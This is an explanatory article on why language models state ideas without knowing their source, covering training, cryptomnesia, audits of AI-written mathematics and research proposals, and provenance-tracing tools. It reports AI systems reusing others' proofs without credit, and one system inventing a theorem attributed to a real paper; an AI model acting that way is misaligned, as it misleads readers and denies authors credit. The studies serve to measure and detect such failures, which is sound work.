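# How language models should attribute ideas they cannot trace to a source

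## Why a model can state an idea without knowing its source

Attribution means saying whose idea, argument or wording something is. People do it with footnotes, links, or a remark like "my sister pointed this out". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learned to write from an enormous body of other people's text. Much of what they produce therefore draws on earlier work, but the model often has no record of which work.

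Suppose a woman writing to her town council asks a chatbot for an argument against the council's plan to save money by closing the public library on Sundays. It replies that people who work all week can visit only at the weekend, so they would lose half of the days they can use the library, while a retired visitor would lose one day in seven. She likes the argument and asks whether the chatbot came up with it.

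An untraceable idea is one that a model states without any record, in its context or its memory, of where it came from. The idea may come from one librarian's blog, from a hundred letters to local newspapers, or from no particular text at all. If a user asks whether the idea is the model's own, the model has no grounds for answering "yes", which would imply that it thought of the idea, or "no", which would imply that somebody else did.

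### What training keeps and what it drops

Before training, engineers gather web pages, books, articles and code, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The goal of training is to find the weights θ that maximise the sum of log P(x; θ) over all documents x, where P(x; θ) is the probability the model assigns to the text of x.

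That sum can be computed without knowing who wrote x. Each document shifts the weights a little, and later documents shift the same weights again. The finished model contains no record of which document changed what. The information stored in its weights this way is called its parametric memory.

Training text includes bylines, so a model can learn to associate names with ideas. If "veil of ignorance" appears near the name of the philosopher John Rawls thousands of times in that text, the model will readily produce one after the other. But this association between words reflects only which name usually appears near an idea. It is a good guide to the source of a famous idea, but a poor one for a point somebody made once in a comment thread, and a misleading one when ten later writers have retold the point under their own bylines.

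Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, and blame standard training practice. For example, to keep the processors busy, training programs routinely pack several documents into a single sequence with only an end marker between them. When Khalifa and colleagues added an identifier to each document and let the model attend across those boundaries, attribution suffered badly because the model linked one document's identifier to facts from its neighbours. The identifiers became useful only after they stopped the model from attending across documents. Storing facts without their sources is therefore a result of how models are usually trained, and it can be changed. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) likewise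 teaches a model to link passages to document titles.

A model can also state an idea without its original wording. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) distinguishes fitting the exact sentences of the training text from storing the knowledge in them. A model may have memorised every sentence about a person and still fail to answer a question about that person. When it does answer correctly, it states the fact in words that suit the question, so the original sentence is no longer there as a clue to the source. That work dealt with facts. Arguments probably behave similarly, though they are harder to test.

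All of this applies equally to chat answers, Python functions and research papers, because the training procedure is the same. Code differs in that the author's name and the licence are often at the top of the file, so a model can later write out a function from the middle without reproducing either.

### Text the model is reading now

When the chatbot first searches the web, the search tool places the text of a page in the model's context, the material it can read while it writes. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes the contrast with training, in what it acknowledges are simplified terms, as one between weights, which hold what the model learned in training, and activations, the temporary values that the network computes from the present input. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly distinguishes parametric memory from recall from context.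 A retrieved page usually comes with a title and an address, and the model can copy both. If the chatbot had found a librarian's post containing the Sunday argument, it could have linked to the post, and the letter-writer could have read it.

Her reading would confirm that the post contains the argument, but not that the model took the argument from the post. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that a retrieved page may also have been in the training data. The model can then write text that agrees with the page while relying only on what it learned in training, and the wording can be the same as if it had used the page.

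Yu and colleagues compared the activations of nine open-weight model variants with and without a passage in the context. Some passages came from old Wikipedia dumps, which the models had presumably seen in training, and some were newer. Scores based on how probable a model found the passage barely separated old from new, reaching only 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based on the activations reached 0.71 to 0.95. Exposure in training therefore leaves a trace inside the model that is hard to detect from its output. They stress that even this signal cannot establish which source a particular answer drew on, and chatbot users have no access to activations anyway.

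A link to a retrieved page is therefore good evidence that the page supports a claim, but weaker evidence that the claim came from the page. The evidence of origin is weaker still when the model searched after answering, because the page may support the Sunday argument without having played any part in producing it.

### Four histories for the same words

Suppose someone could see the full provenance of the Sunday argument, meaning its actual history, including the documents the model learned it from. They might find that a newspaper columnist wrote the sentence about one day in seven and that the model changed a word or two. This is *near-verbatim wording*, and a search engine has a fair chance of finding the column if it is online.

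Another possibility is that one librarian had worked out the comparison between working and retired visitors, and the model reworded it. This would be a *paraphrased specific idea*. A search for matching text finds nothing, even though the librarian may deserve more credit than the columnist.

In a *new combination of known ideas*, the model would have combined the common habit of asking who a cut hurts with equally common remarks about weekend opening, which no earlier text had done in the same way. In a *rediscovery*, the argument already existed, for example in a letter that a local paper printed in 1974 and nobody digitised, but the model worked it out from the facts in the question.

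The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, encountered this problem when they asked experts to compare research documents written by language models with published work. Their scale gives a 5 to a proposal whose method matches those of one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 to one that mixes and matches a significant part of its method from two or three. A 3 means decent similarity without an exact correspondence, and a 1 means complete originality. A paraphrased specific idea scores 5. A 4 is harder to classify, because a proposal that joins two borrowed methods is a combination but still contains two research groups' specific ideas. Gupta and Pruthi count it as plagiarism, which seems right for research, because having only combined existing ideas is a good defence when the parts are common property, but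 here they have identifiable owners.

A proposal that independently repeated a published method would score 5 on the scale, the same as one that copied it, because the experts were grading resemblance, which is all a reader can see. Copying and rediscovery are even harder to tell apart in short texts. An expert can compare a research method with an earlier one step by step, but a two-sentence argument or a ten-line function has few parts to compare and can easily match an earlier one by coincidence.

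An idea's earlier source can be easy to miss, even in closely scrutinized work. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the agent solved number 1089 correctly. Human auditors then discovered that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered it. Its authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős problem.

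The team read the logs of the agent's reasoning to check that it had not taken the solution directly from the paper, and classed the result as an independent rediscovery. They acknowledged that the solution could still have reached the model indirectly, through intermediate sources or during pretraining, and called this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

Until someone found the 1981 remark, the solution could pass for a new combination of known techniques. After that, the model could have either rediscovered the idea or paraphrased it. If the training data included the paper, or a later text that used the remark, the model may have restated the idea; if not, it found the idea independently. It is also conceivable that the model copied the wording almost verbatim from an intermediate text that nobody has compared with the solution. The solution's text can't show which of these happened, because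 it would be the same in each case.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, generalizes the complaint. Companies keep their training data closed, and models do not record which documents a stretch of output came from, so a user cannot reliably tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source or a blend of a few. For Mossel, whether an output is evidence of reasoning or plagiarism depends on whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. Open data would help and would expose a good deal of copying, but this test would not settle cases like number 1089. A model could have been trained on a remark and still have derived the result without it. A search that finds nothing may also have missed the same idea in another formulation or language, as Mossel acknowledges.

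### Cryptomnesia, and where the likeness ends

People also lose track of sources. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) defines cryptomnesia, psychologists' term for unconscious plagiarism, as claiming another person's idea without remembering having encountered it.

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in the laboratory in 1989. They had students in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each student then tried to recall only their own items, and afterwards to add new ones that nobody had named. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), reports that 75% of the participants plagiarised at least once in the recall task and 70% did so when adding new items. But plagiarised items made up only 7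 to 9 percent of all answers, according to Hot Air's *The accidental plagiarist in all of us* (2016).

Later researchers have repeated the result many times, but it has weaknesses. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, note that Brown and Murphy made people recall as many items as they had originally given, so some of the apparent plagiarism may have been guesses to fill the sheet. In *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998), participants repeated real members of a category more often than chance would predict but did not repeat invented ones, which suggests that the effect may be weaker for original material than for words like "tennis". However, *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more plagiarism in a word puzzle than Brown and Murphy had. Trying to avoid plagiarism does not seem to prevent it. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding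 Unconscious Plagiarism*, recounts an experiment in which researchers offered money to anyone who avoided plagiarising, and no participant earned it.

The leading explanation is the source-monitoring framework, which holds that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities: how much sound and setting it contains, what they felt, and how much mental work went with it. When those cues mislead, people misjudge the source. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students write down three ways to improve ideas that others in their group had proposed. This doubled the rate at which the students recalled such ideas as their own a week later. Improving an idea takes the same sort of effort as inventing one, and the students apparently mistook one for the other. People also attribute their own ideas to others. In experiments by Hollins and colleagues, people trying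 to recall a partner's ideas included their own more often than they claimed the partner's as their own.

A model that states an idea it cannot trace produces a result similar to cryptomnesia, but the cause is different. The student in the experiment heard "tennis" from a particular person and later misinterpreted what remained of that memory. Ordinary pretraining leaves a model no comparable memory to misinterpret. Elliman describes experiments in which people plagiarised less when researchers told them to watch their sources carefully, but an instruction cannot help a model recover a source label that training never stored. At best, it can make the model more cautious or prompt it to search.

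A second difference is that the user may never have seen the source, whereas a person with cryptomnesia once did. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher who drafts a manuscript with ChatGPT and passes on an insight from an obscure 1975 paper. The researcher has never seen the paper, has forgotten nothing and intends no deceit, but the 1975 author still goes without credit.

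The human comparison fits better within a single conversation, where a record does exist. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families a word-pair test designed for people. Each model either repeated a word the user had supplied or made one up, and was then asked which it had done. When the question came immediately, all six correctly identified their own words every time. When it came only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified about 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, with two answers to choose from. The models could therefore lose track of authorship within one conversation, though they are fairly small and well behind the current leaders, and the test covered single words in a chat rather than ideas from training.

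### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it names the author of an idea a hundred times, with 80% confidence each time, about eighty of the names should be correct. If only fifty are, the model is overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated on average without helping readers decide which attributions to trust. For example, a model that gives every attribution 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but to help readers it would need to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In the delayed word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, confidence on a six-point scale, averaged over the trials, was practically the same for correct and incorrect answers. It depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct.

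## How often models present other people's ideas without credit

Nobody is likely to find out whether some librarian published the Sunday argument first. The search would take hours, and a match could easily be a coincidence. Uncredited ideas are easier to count in research mathematics, because a proof has many parts to compare and specialists usually know the papers closest to it.

### Ten problems with unpublished solutions

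First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. For its second batch, in June 2026, contributors supplied ten problems they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared in public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes running four systems on them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, draft and check its work. ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zürich, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

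ProofCouncil lost its answer to Problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Two or three experts refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. They gave most weight to correctness, but the organisers also asked them to comment on attribution. Under the rules, the worst verdict a correct solution could receive for bad citations was "minor revisions".

OpenAI's team had prompted ChatGPT to give a full proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and the harnesses tried to check the systems' citations.

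### A proof with someone else's labels

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band, unless the strip is too short for its width. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, which settled a conjecture from 1977.

For First Proof, Schwartz changed the setting. Paper bends without stretching, but the new problem concerned strips made of triangles that a map into space may distort in certain ways. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, which required proving a lower bound of √3 and constructing strips that come as close to it as one likes. The theorem in Schwartz's paper did not cover this setting. In a statement registered before the test, he predicted that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise his paper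 as relevant and translate its argument. He said a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

All three systems that solved the problem translated Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's lower bound followed his paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. The UCLA harness reproduced his reasoning with superficial changes and the same labels. Its bibliography listed two much older papers on Möbius bands but omitted his. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that those papers were there and "mine is not".

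ChatGPT cited Schwartz, but only as background for the construction, so readers would not have learned that the lower bound also closely followed his work. Someone who only checked the bibliography for his name would have found nothing wrong.

Momus was the only system to credit Schwartz for the lower bound. It applied his theorem as though it covered the new setting, instead of adapting his argument, and the referees rejected the solution.

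Some of the work seems to have been new. The same document that contained the uncredited lower bound also contained a construction by ProofCouncil that used six triangles in a way that surprised and impressed the referees. But Abouzaid and colleagues write that solutions like these would have been "flagged for plagiarism" if a human had submitted them.

### Counting the faults

The organisers classified the referees' complaints about attribution as missing citations, incorrect citations, or both. Incorrect citations include wrong references, real works that do not support the claim, and invented references. At least 24 of the 39 solutions had a citation fault.

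| System | Solutions | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Momus | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All systems | 39 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 24 |

These are minimum counts. They leave out, for example, the UCLA solution to Problem 7. The editors called its citations potentially misleading for implying that a standard theorem was due to a textbook author.

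In one of its incorrect citations, ChatGPT invented a theorem for Problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT had contributed. This "Quoted Theorem" was practically equivalent to the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and ChatGPT deduced the answer from it in a few steps. It credited the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper is real but contains no such statement, as all three referees noticed. Guth was still the right person to credit, because the result came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoc. This is an unsupported citation, similar to the fabricated citations that other researchers have audited in bulk. It is nearly the reverse of uncredited reuse, since it credits a paper with something the paper doesn't contain.

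Missing citations are more directly relevant to uncredited reuse, and fifteen solutions had at least one. Some omissions were serious. On Problem 3, Momus repeated an argument by Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz without naming them. The mathematicians who set the problem had generalised the same argument in their own solution, and they credited it in their statement. Other omissions were less serious. On Problem 9, ProofCouncil listed the right papers in its bibliography but did not cite them in the text, where it called recent results "standard". Its proof for Problem 5 was novel and essentially flawless, and the referees only wanted a citation where it used a known technique.

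Fifteen in 39 is therefore too high an estimate of the plagiarism rate. It also leaves out ChatGPT's solution to Problem 2, which the organisers classed under incorrect citations even though its lower bound followed Schwartz without credit.

The table also doesn't rank the systems by how carefully they give credit. Momus has the fewest faults, but the referees rejected nine of its ten solutions, and a proof that fails early draws on less earlier work that needs credit. Its developers also reported that timeouts had corrupted the run. The other three systems share a base model, so their results are closer to three trials of one model than to tests of three different models.

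### When resemblance is evidence of copying

First Proof incidentally suggests that a shared strategy is weak evidence that one proof came from another. Its contributors kept their solutions off the internet and agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems, except in tests where the provider retained no data. Even so, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 used ideas very similar to those in the human solution, and ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 followed the same general strategy as the human one. Unless something leaked, neither system can have copied the human solution. The humans and the models may have drawn on the same literature, or each problem may have few workable approaches.

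Problem 2 is different because many of the matching details were optional. Another mathematician might well choose T as a label, or call a T-shaped arrangement of lines a "T-pattern", but would be much less likely to arrive independently at all of Schwartz's terms and labels, in passages that follow his paper line by line. The systems almost certainly took the argument from his paper or from a text based on it.

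Problem 1 is less clear. The referees criticised the UCLA harness and ChatGPT for not citing the logician Dan Turetsky, whose published technique their solutions resembled. One referee called the omission "a serious and very concerning oversight" if the system was aware of Turetsky's work, and especially if that work had inspired the solution. The referee thought this reasonably likely, partly because the problem shares keywords with the title of one of Turetsky's papers. But the shared keywords show only that the paper would have been easy to find.

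Even when a model has clearly copied an argument, it may be unclear how the model got it. The test machines allowed the harnesses to fetch papers, so Schwartz's article may have been in a model's context while it wrote. ChatGPT's run on Problem 2 used about 100,000 input tokens, far more than the problem and prompt contain, which suggests that it too was reading other text, perhaps search results. If a system had the article in its context, it could have traced the argument but left out the author's name. If the argument came from parametric memory, the system would have needed to search for its author. The finished proofs look the same either way, but First Proof published the systems' logs, which someone could check.

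### The third batch

In October 2026 First Proof repeated the exercise with new problems and newer models. About 30 referees graded five systems double blind and scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). They judged the citations adequate in only 4 of the 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (First Proof, results announcement, 2026) and in 7 of the 10 by ProofCouncil, which now used Astra as its base model.

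Astra solved seven problems correctly and ProofCouncil solved nine, so at least three of Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations.

In June the referees had found only one of ChatGPT's ten solutions and three of ProofCouncil's nine free of attribution faults. First Proof concludes that the leading models now cite the literature substantially better than before, and the numbers are consistent with that. It is hard to say how much better, because a rating of "adequate" may allow small slips that counted as faults in June, and some problems have more literature to cite than others. The gap between Astra and ProofCouncil is more informative, since both worked on the same problems in the same week. It suggests that repeated checking improves attribution, although ProofCouncil also used models from Anthropic and Google.

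### Research proposals with unnamed sources

Gupta and Pruthi looked for uncredited reuse in 50 AI-written research documents on language technology. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using software Chenglei Si and colleagues had released in 2024. Four were proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten were papers that the developers of a system called The AI Scientist had showcased.

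Si's team had earlier asked experts to rate AI and human proposals, and the experts found the AI proposals more novel. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked their 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Each expert received five of the new proposals, all in their own specialty, and chose three. They considered only papers available by April 2024, when the model's training data ended. They then scored each document on the five-point similarity scale, where 5 is the closest match and both 4 and 5 count as plagiarism. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

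The source authors confirmed uncredited borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in another six cases, and including those raises the figure to 36%. The experts judged only two documents completely original. Five of the 14 showcased documents were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals, even though the developers had presumably showcased work they were proud of.

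One showcased proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a method for estimating how far to trust a model's answer. The model answers the same question several times, then judges how well each pair of answers agrees. The method turns these judgements into a graph and calculates a confidence score from it. A 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun had already described the same sequence of steps. Their "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph" in the proposal. The two methods score the graph somewhat differently, but Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed that the proposal was plagiarised.

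Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. But a model can also store an idea without its original wording, which could explain the new vocabulary. Here, too, the source may have been in the context, because Si's software first retrieves relevant papers and then prompts the model for ideas based on them.

### Why plagiarism detectors missed the cases

Si's software included a plagiarism check. The model searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and stopped after ten rounds of queries or 100 papers. It then compared the proposal with each of the ten most similar papers. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that experts later scored at 5 had all passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also ran the confirmed cases through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, which identified none of the sources. OpenScholar,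 a system for searching scientific literature, suggested the right paper in one case.

To find out which step of plagiarism detection was failing, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals and told it to paraphrase skilfully enough to avoid detection. Given a proposal and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the plagiarism 88.8% of the time and GPT-4o 89.0%. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude succeeded 51.3% of the time and GPT-4o 68.5%. From memory alone, Claude succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%, probably because GPT-4o had written the proposals. Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

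The hard part is therefore finding the right paper to compare. Turnitin looks for matching text, and a thorough paraphrase contains little of it. A literature search can in principle find a paraphrased source, but a query about "resonance" will probably miss a paper about adjacency matrices.

Every proposal in this test was plagiarised, so the test could not measure false alarms. A program that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. The models are also two years old, and today's search agents may retrieve sources much better. But better retrieval has not solved the whole problem if six of ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra still had inadequate citations.

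### What the choice of problems and referees does to the rates

First Proof's organisers dropped two candidate problems because preliminary tests had turned up published results that nearly solved them. Those problems would have made uncredited reuse easy, so dropping them probably lowered the count of such cases. Problem 2 raised it, because Schwartz had designed the problem so that the obvious approach used his own paper.

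The referees were specialists suggested by the problem authors, and they caught far more missing credit than most readers would have. One of those who judged Problem 2 was evidently Schwartz himself, who would almost certainly recognise his own labels. Still, the referees met for only two days, and they could not have noticed the omission of a paper that none of them knew.

The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study had been told what to look for, which may have led them to see more copying than there was. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source paper lowered the score by two points or more. These researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since a confirmed case means credit for them. But the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think their rates are probably a lower bound. Because the study covered only 50 documents, sampling error alone gives the confirmed rate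 of 24% a range of roughly 14% to 37%.

Neither study has a human baseline, because neither mixed human-written work in with the AI documents and had experts search it with the same suspicion. First Proof did have a referee read each human solution, but for clarity and correctness. Uncredited reuse is evidently common in AI-written research, but it is not known whether it is more common there than in research by people, who also forget sources and skip citations. Public disputes over AI companies' announcements cannot settle this, because they involve only the cases that somebody noticed.

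### Outside research writing

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University made an early attempt at a broader count in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2023). They compared 210,000 texts generated by GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with the kind of web text it had learned from. They found verbatim copying, paraphrase and reuse of ideas, all of which were more common in larger models. GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text and had no means of looking up a source, so its rates reveal little about current chatbots. The study's advantage over First Proof was that the researchers could compare the output with training text, which companies now keep closed.

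Gupta and Pruthi also cite Ximing Lu and colleagues (2024), who found substantial verbatim matches between AI-written poems and text on the web. That finding is about phrases rather than ideas, and many phrases in a poem can't be credited to any particular person.

These studies give no rate for ordinary conversation, and it is not obvious what the rate would be a percentage of. Chatbots give most advice and explanation without naming anyone, and usually nobody needs to be credited. A useful rate would count only replies that contain a specific idea with an identifiable owner, and someone would first have to find those owners. The mathematics results give some reason for pessimism. Those systems were told to cite and had long running times, yet they still left out the authors they followed. A chatbot that answers in seconds without that instruction is unlikely to do better when a specific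 idea does have an owner.

Code is closer to mathematics, because a programmer can compare two functions step by step. An unusual variable name in both is the same sort of evidence as Schwartz's labels. A match between two short, conventional functions is much weaker evidence, because many programmers would write them the same way.

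## Finding out what can be known about an idea's origin

First Proof's referees could judge where a proof came from only by reading it. A user can also ask the model, which takes a few seconds. The developer can also search the training data or estimate how much particular documents affected the answer.

### Asking the model

Models can often report whether an answer came from a document in the conversation. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as "What is the capital of France?" They then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document stated that the capital was Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo", as instructed, and credited the document. When the document was about melting snow, they answered "Paris" and credited their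 own knowledge. One model sometimes refused to answer when the document was irrelevant, but otherwise at least 92% of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected report.

A model's report of where its answer came from depends on something it retains from answering. When the researchers swapped the document after the answer, the report never changed, although the models could quote the new document. The researchers then tested the cache, which holds the values a model computes as it reads the question and writes the answer. When they copied it between runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, every report matched the run the cache came from. For example, a model whose only document was about snow reported that "Paris" had come from the document.

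This trace still doesn't establish where an answer came from. If the document says that Paris is the capital of France, the models cite the document, though they would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues cannot tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. A link to the librarian's post is ambiguous in the same way. A report of "knowledge" means only that the idea came from training and doesn't identify who it came from.

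A model's activations can show when in training it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with invented names in place of the real ones. Using the model's activations, a simple classifier could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time. After some extra training, the model's own answers identified the stage a name belonged to with about 80% accuracy. A developer who used news articles at one stage and textbooks at another might therefore get a model to identify which kind of text a fact came from. But the classifier did no better than chance when the researchers mixed the six sets together from the start, and developers usually shuffle their documents during pretraining.

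Models can sometimes name the author of a text. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) asked models who had written various literary excerpts, and the models did better the more popular the author was. A model would probably not recognise the librarian's writing.

A user might instead ask the chatbot how it arrived at the Sunday argument, and it might reply that it compared the number of days each group can visit. This explanation is plausible but may be wrong. Afendulev and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that a model's account of its own computation need not match the computation. The chatbot could give the same explanation if it had copied the argument from a column.

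### Testing whether a model recognises a text

Another approach, called membership inference, tests whether a model was trained on a passage by measuring the probability the model assigns to it, rather than by asking the model. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a passage from that text should get a higher probability than a comparable new one.

According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a careful evaluation across model sizes and kinds of text found that most tests for whether a model was trained on a passage did barely better than chance. Some of the apparent successes came from badly matched passages. If all the passages the model was trained on are old and all the others are recent, a test can score well by separating old text from new.

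That problem may also affect the more promising results from activations, because the familiar passages that Yu and colleagues used were older than the new ones. Their signal still worked when they matched the passages by topic, but it failed on a second benchmark that they had included as a control. Even a perfect test would have limited use here, because someone must already have the passage. The letter-writer would have to find the column she suspects before she could check it.

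### Matching an answer against the training data

A developer can search for the column directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds passages of a model's answer in those data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this means searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

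1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. It drops any stretch that is part of a longer match, and no stretch may run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long stretches and unusual words give the lowest scores. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, which comes to 23 stretches for a 450-token answer.
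3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that favours documents sharing rare words with the user's prompt and the answer.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the program looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in that order and checks the two neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics processors, though the index needed 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

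Suppose the training data include a newspaper column with this sentence: "Close the library on Sundays and a working family loses half its visits, while a pensioner loses one day in seven." If the chatbot's answer contains the same sentence, the first step finds all 21 words as one stretch. If each word makes up a thousandth of the training text, the stretch scores 10⁻⁶³, far lower than an ordinary phrase, so the second step keeps it. The third step retrieves the column. If the model had changed "pensioner" to "retiree", the match would split into stretches of 15 and five words, and the longer one would still lead to the column.

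Now suppose the chatbot writes: "People with weekday jobs can only come at the weekend, so this cut takes one of their two days. Anyone who is retired still has six left." The argument is the same, but no two consecutive words match the column's sentence. Unless the rest of the answer shares some other phrase with the column, OLMoTrace will not retrieve the column. The ranking in the fifth step can't help, because it covers only documents already retrieved. The user may not notice the failure, since the second step always keeps some stretches of the answer. For example, the tool might highlight "can only come at the weekend" and link it to a page about a swimming club.

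Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. Even the top-ranked documents are often only loosely relevant. They had GPT-4o rate relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first document averaged 1.82.

Exact matching has a similar weakness with code, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a function does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Longer snippets contain more renamed variables, each of which breaks the match, and the short pieces that still match occur in many unrelated programs.

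Where the matches fall in an answer also matters, because a tool can match plenty of wording without finding a source for the conclusion. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part, so its low share does not show that the decisions were original.

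### Confident wording without a source

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether a model is especially sure of the next word when it is reciting something. They prompted Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with excerpts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They picked out every run of six tokens in which Pythia had given each token a probability of at least 90%, then searched for these runs in its training data.

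Only 41% of the runs had an exact match. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long drug names recur throughout the medical literature. About 20% of all runs matched 1 to 49 documents, few enough for a person to read. The rest of the matches were mostly common phrases and boilerplate.

The true share of matches is probably somewhat higher, because the search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia and so missed some. But a model can evidently assign very high probability to wording that it did not copy from any one document, so high probability is a poor clue to an idea's source.

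### Searching by meaning

Since exact matching misses paraphrases, a developer might search for documents with a similar meaning. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this in *DataDignity* by writing 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine open-weight models on the articles and reworded versions of them, then asked the models about the contents. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew which article had supplied each answer. They also added decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer.

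The best of eleven standard search methods placed a correct article among its first ten results only 37.3% of the time. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained on examples of answers and their sources reached 52.2%. Some of the questions were deliberately awkward, with words replaced or a role-play added, so ordinary questions should be easier. But searching OLMo's training data should be harder, because they have three billion documents and the test collection had only a few thousand articles and their variants. The Sunday argument also lacks the name or date to search for that a short factual answer usually contains.

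### Influence functions

A search can show that a document resembles an answer, but not that the document affected the answer. Influence functions estimate this effect by calculating how much more or less probable the answer would become if the model trained on one more copy of the document. Developers could in principle measure the effect by retraining the model, but they would have to retrain it separately for every document.

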